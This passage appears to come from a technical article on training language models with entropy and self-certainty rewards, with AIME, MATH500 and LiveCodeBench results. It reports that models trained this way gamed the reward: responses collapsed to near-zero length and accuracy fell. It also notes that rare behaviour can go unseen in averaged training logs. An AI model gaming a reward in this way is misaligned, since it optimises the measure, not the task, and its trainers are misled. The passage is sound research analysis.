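The largest gains came where more responses began to finish within the token limit. Qwen3-8B could already solve 63.3% of the AIME 2026 problems with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, so most of its improvement probably reflects existing ability that the short limit had hidden. The plain length penalty worked even better for this model, raising its accuracy to 42.9%, which suggests that the gain didn't depend on lower entropy. When the team randomly reassigned the length rewards among the responses in a batch, accuracy still rose before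 collapsing.

Formatting accounts for another early gain. Zhang and colleagues separated correct answers from correct formatting for Qwen2.5-3B on MATH500. The scores match those of the self-certainty run:

| Training step | Correct answer in the required format | Correct answer in any format | Wrong format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 291 | 67 |
| 20 | 288 | 289 | 3 |
| 40 | 261 | 235 + 26 = 261 | 2 |

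The last row corrects the paper's total. Zhang and colleagues report 235 correct answers at step 40, but that is the number of wrong answers. Their breakdown by format adds up to 261 correct answers. By step 20, the model had almost stopped making formatting mistakes, which accounts for the whole gain in its score. The number of correct answers had barely changed by then, and by step 40 it had fallen by 30.

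### Collapse under continued training

The same study follows Qwen3-1.7B on a problem that asks for the remainder when a long polynomial is divided. Before training, the model found the correct remainder, −13x + 3, after about 2,800 tokens, but kept rechecking it until it reached its length limit. After 40 steps with the token-entropy reward, it solved the problem briefly and correctly. After 80 steps, it chose a shorter method, added up the x terms incorrectly and gave −5x + 3 without checking.

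Rewarding low total entropy is flawed because a response that ends immediately and with certainty gets the highest possible reward. All the entropy runs of Zhang, Cheng and Chu eventually collapsed, generally later for models that started out better at mathematics. The length penalty has a similar flaw, and they give a full record of response length for one run that used it. Mean length in that run fell from 11,310 to 8,015 tokens by step 65 with almost no change in accuracy. It was 954 tokens at step 90 and zero at step 125, by which point accuracy was also zero.

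Dividing by length doesn't prevent collapse. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 6,753 programming problems with four certainty rewards, all averaged over the tokens of a response. Between steps 10 and 100, mean response length fell from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, depending on the reward, and responses became more repetitive. With ordinary GRPO, which ran the code against tests, mean length was still about 5,300 tokens.

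The token-entropy reward reached its best LiveCodeBench accuracy, 16.6%, at step 30, while GRPO reached 15.4% at step 100. The difference is only about 13 correct programs in 1,116 attempts. All four certainty rewards then levelled off or declined, and self-certainty fell to 9.3% by step 200.

This study also includes a rank-based comparison, which average log-probabilities can't provide. For each certainty measure, Jin, Zhao and colleagues estimated how much more often correct programs scored above wrong ones than below them. The relationship between certainty and correctness was weaker after training with self-certainty than after GRPO. Certainty had risen for both correct and wrong programs, so it had become less useful for predicting which ones would work.

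Switching to GRPO afterwards worked best when the team did it early. From a self-certainty checkpoint at step 50, another 40 steps of GRPO brought accuracy to 15.1%, but from step 105 it reached only 12.0%. The token-entropy runs reached 15.1% from step 50 and 14.8% from step 105, so a collapse in entropy didn't always cause lasting damage.

Raising entropy without regard to correctness doesn't work either. In *ETR* (2026), a study of shorter reasoning, rewarding maximum entropy produced responses of maximum length with almost no correct answers. The paper's own method rewards a downward trend in entropy during a response, together with a correct answer. Without the correctness reward, responses stayed short but accuracy dropped substantially.

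### What a low value supports

Suppose the logged entropy, averaged over all sampled tokens, is 0.02 nats at the sampling temperature. On those prompts and at that temperature, someone with the policy's probabilities could correctly guess at least 98% of the tokens, each from the text before it. The perplexity of the policy's own samples is about 1.02. The policy can still produce many different texts and answers.

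Showing that an answer is predictable requires repeated samples from the same prompt. If 64 responses all give the same answer, the probability of a different answer is probably below 5%. This measures only the policy's consistency, and checking whether the policy is right requires comparing its answer with the correct one.

Low average entropy also doesn't rule out rare behaviour. Suppose that at one step of a 1,000-token response, the policy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a different kind of response. That possibility adds about 0.001 nats at its own step and about 0.000001 nats to the mean, too little to notice in a training log. In a million responses, it would still happen about 100 times.
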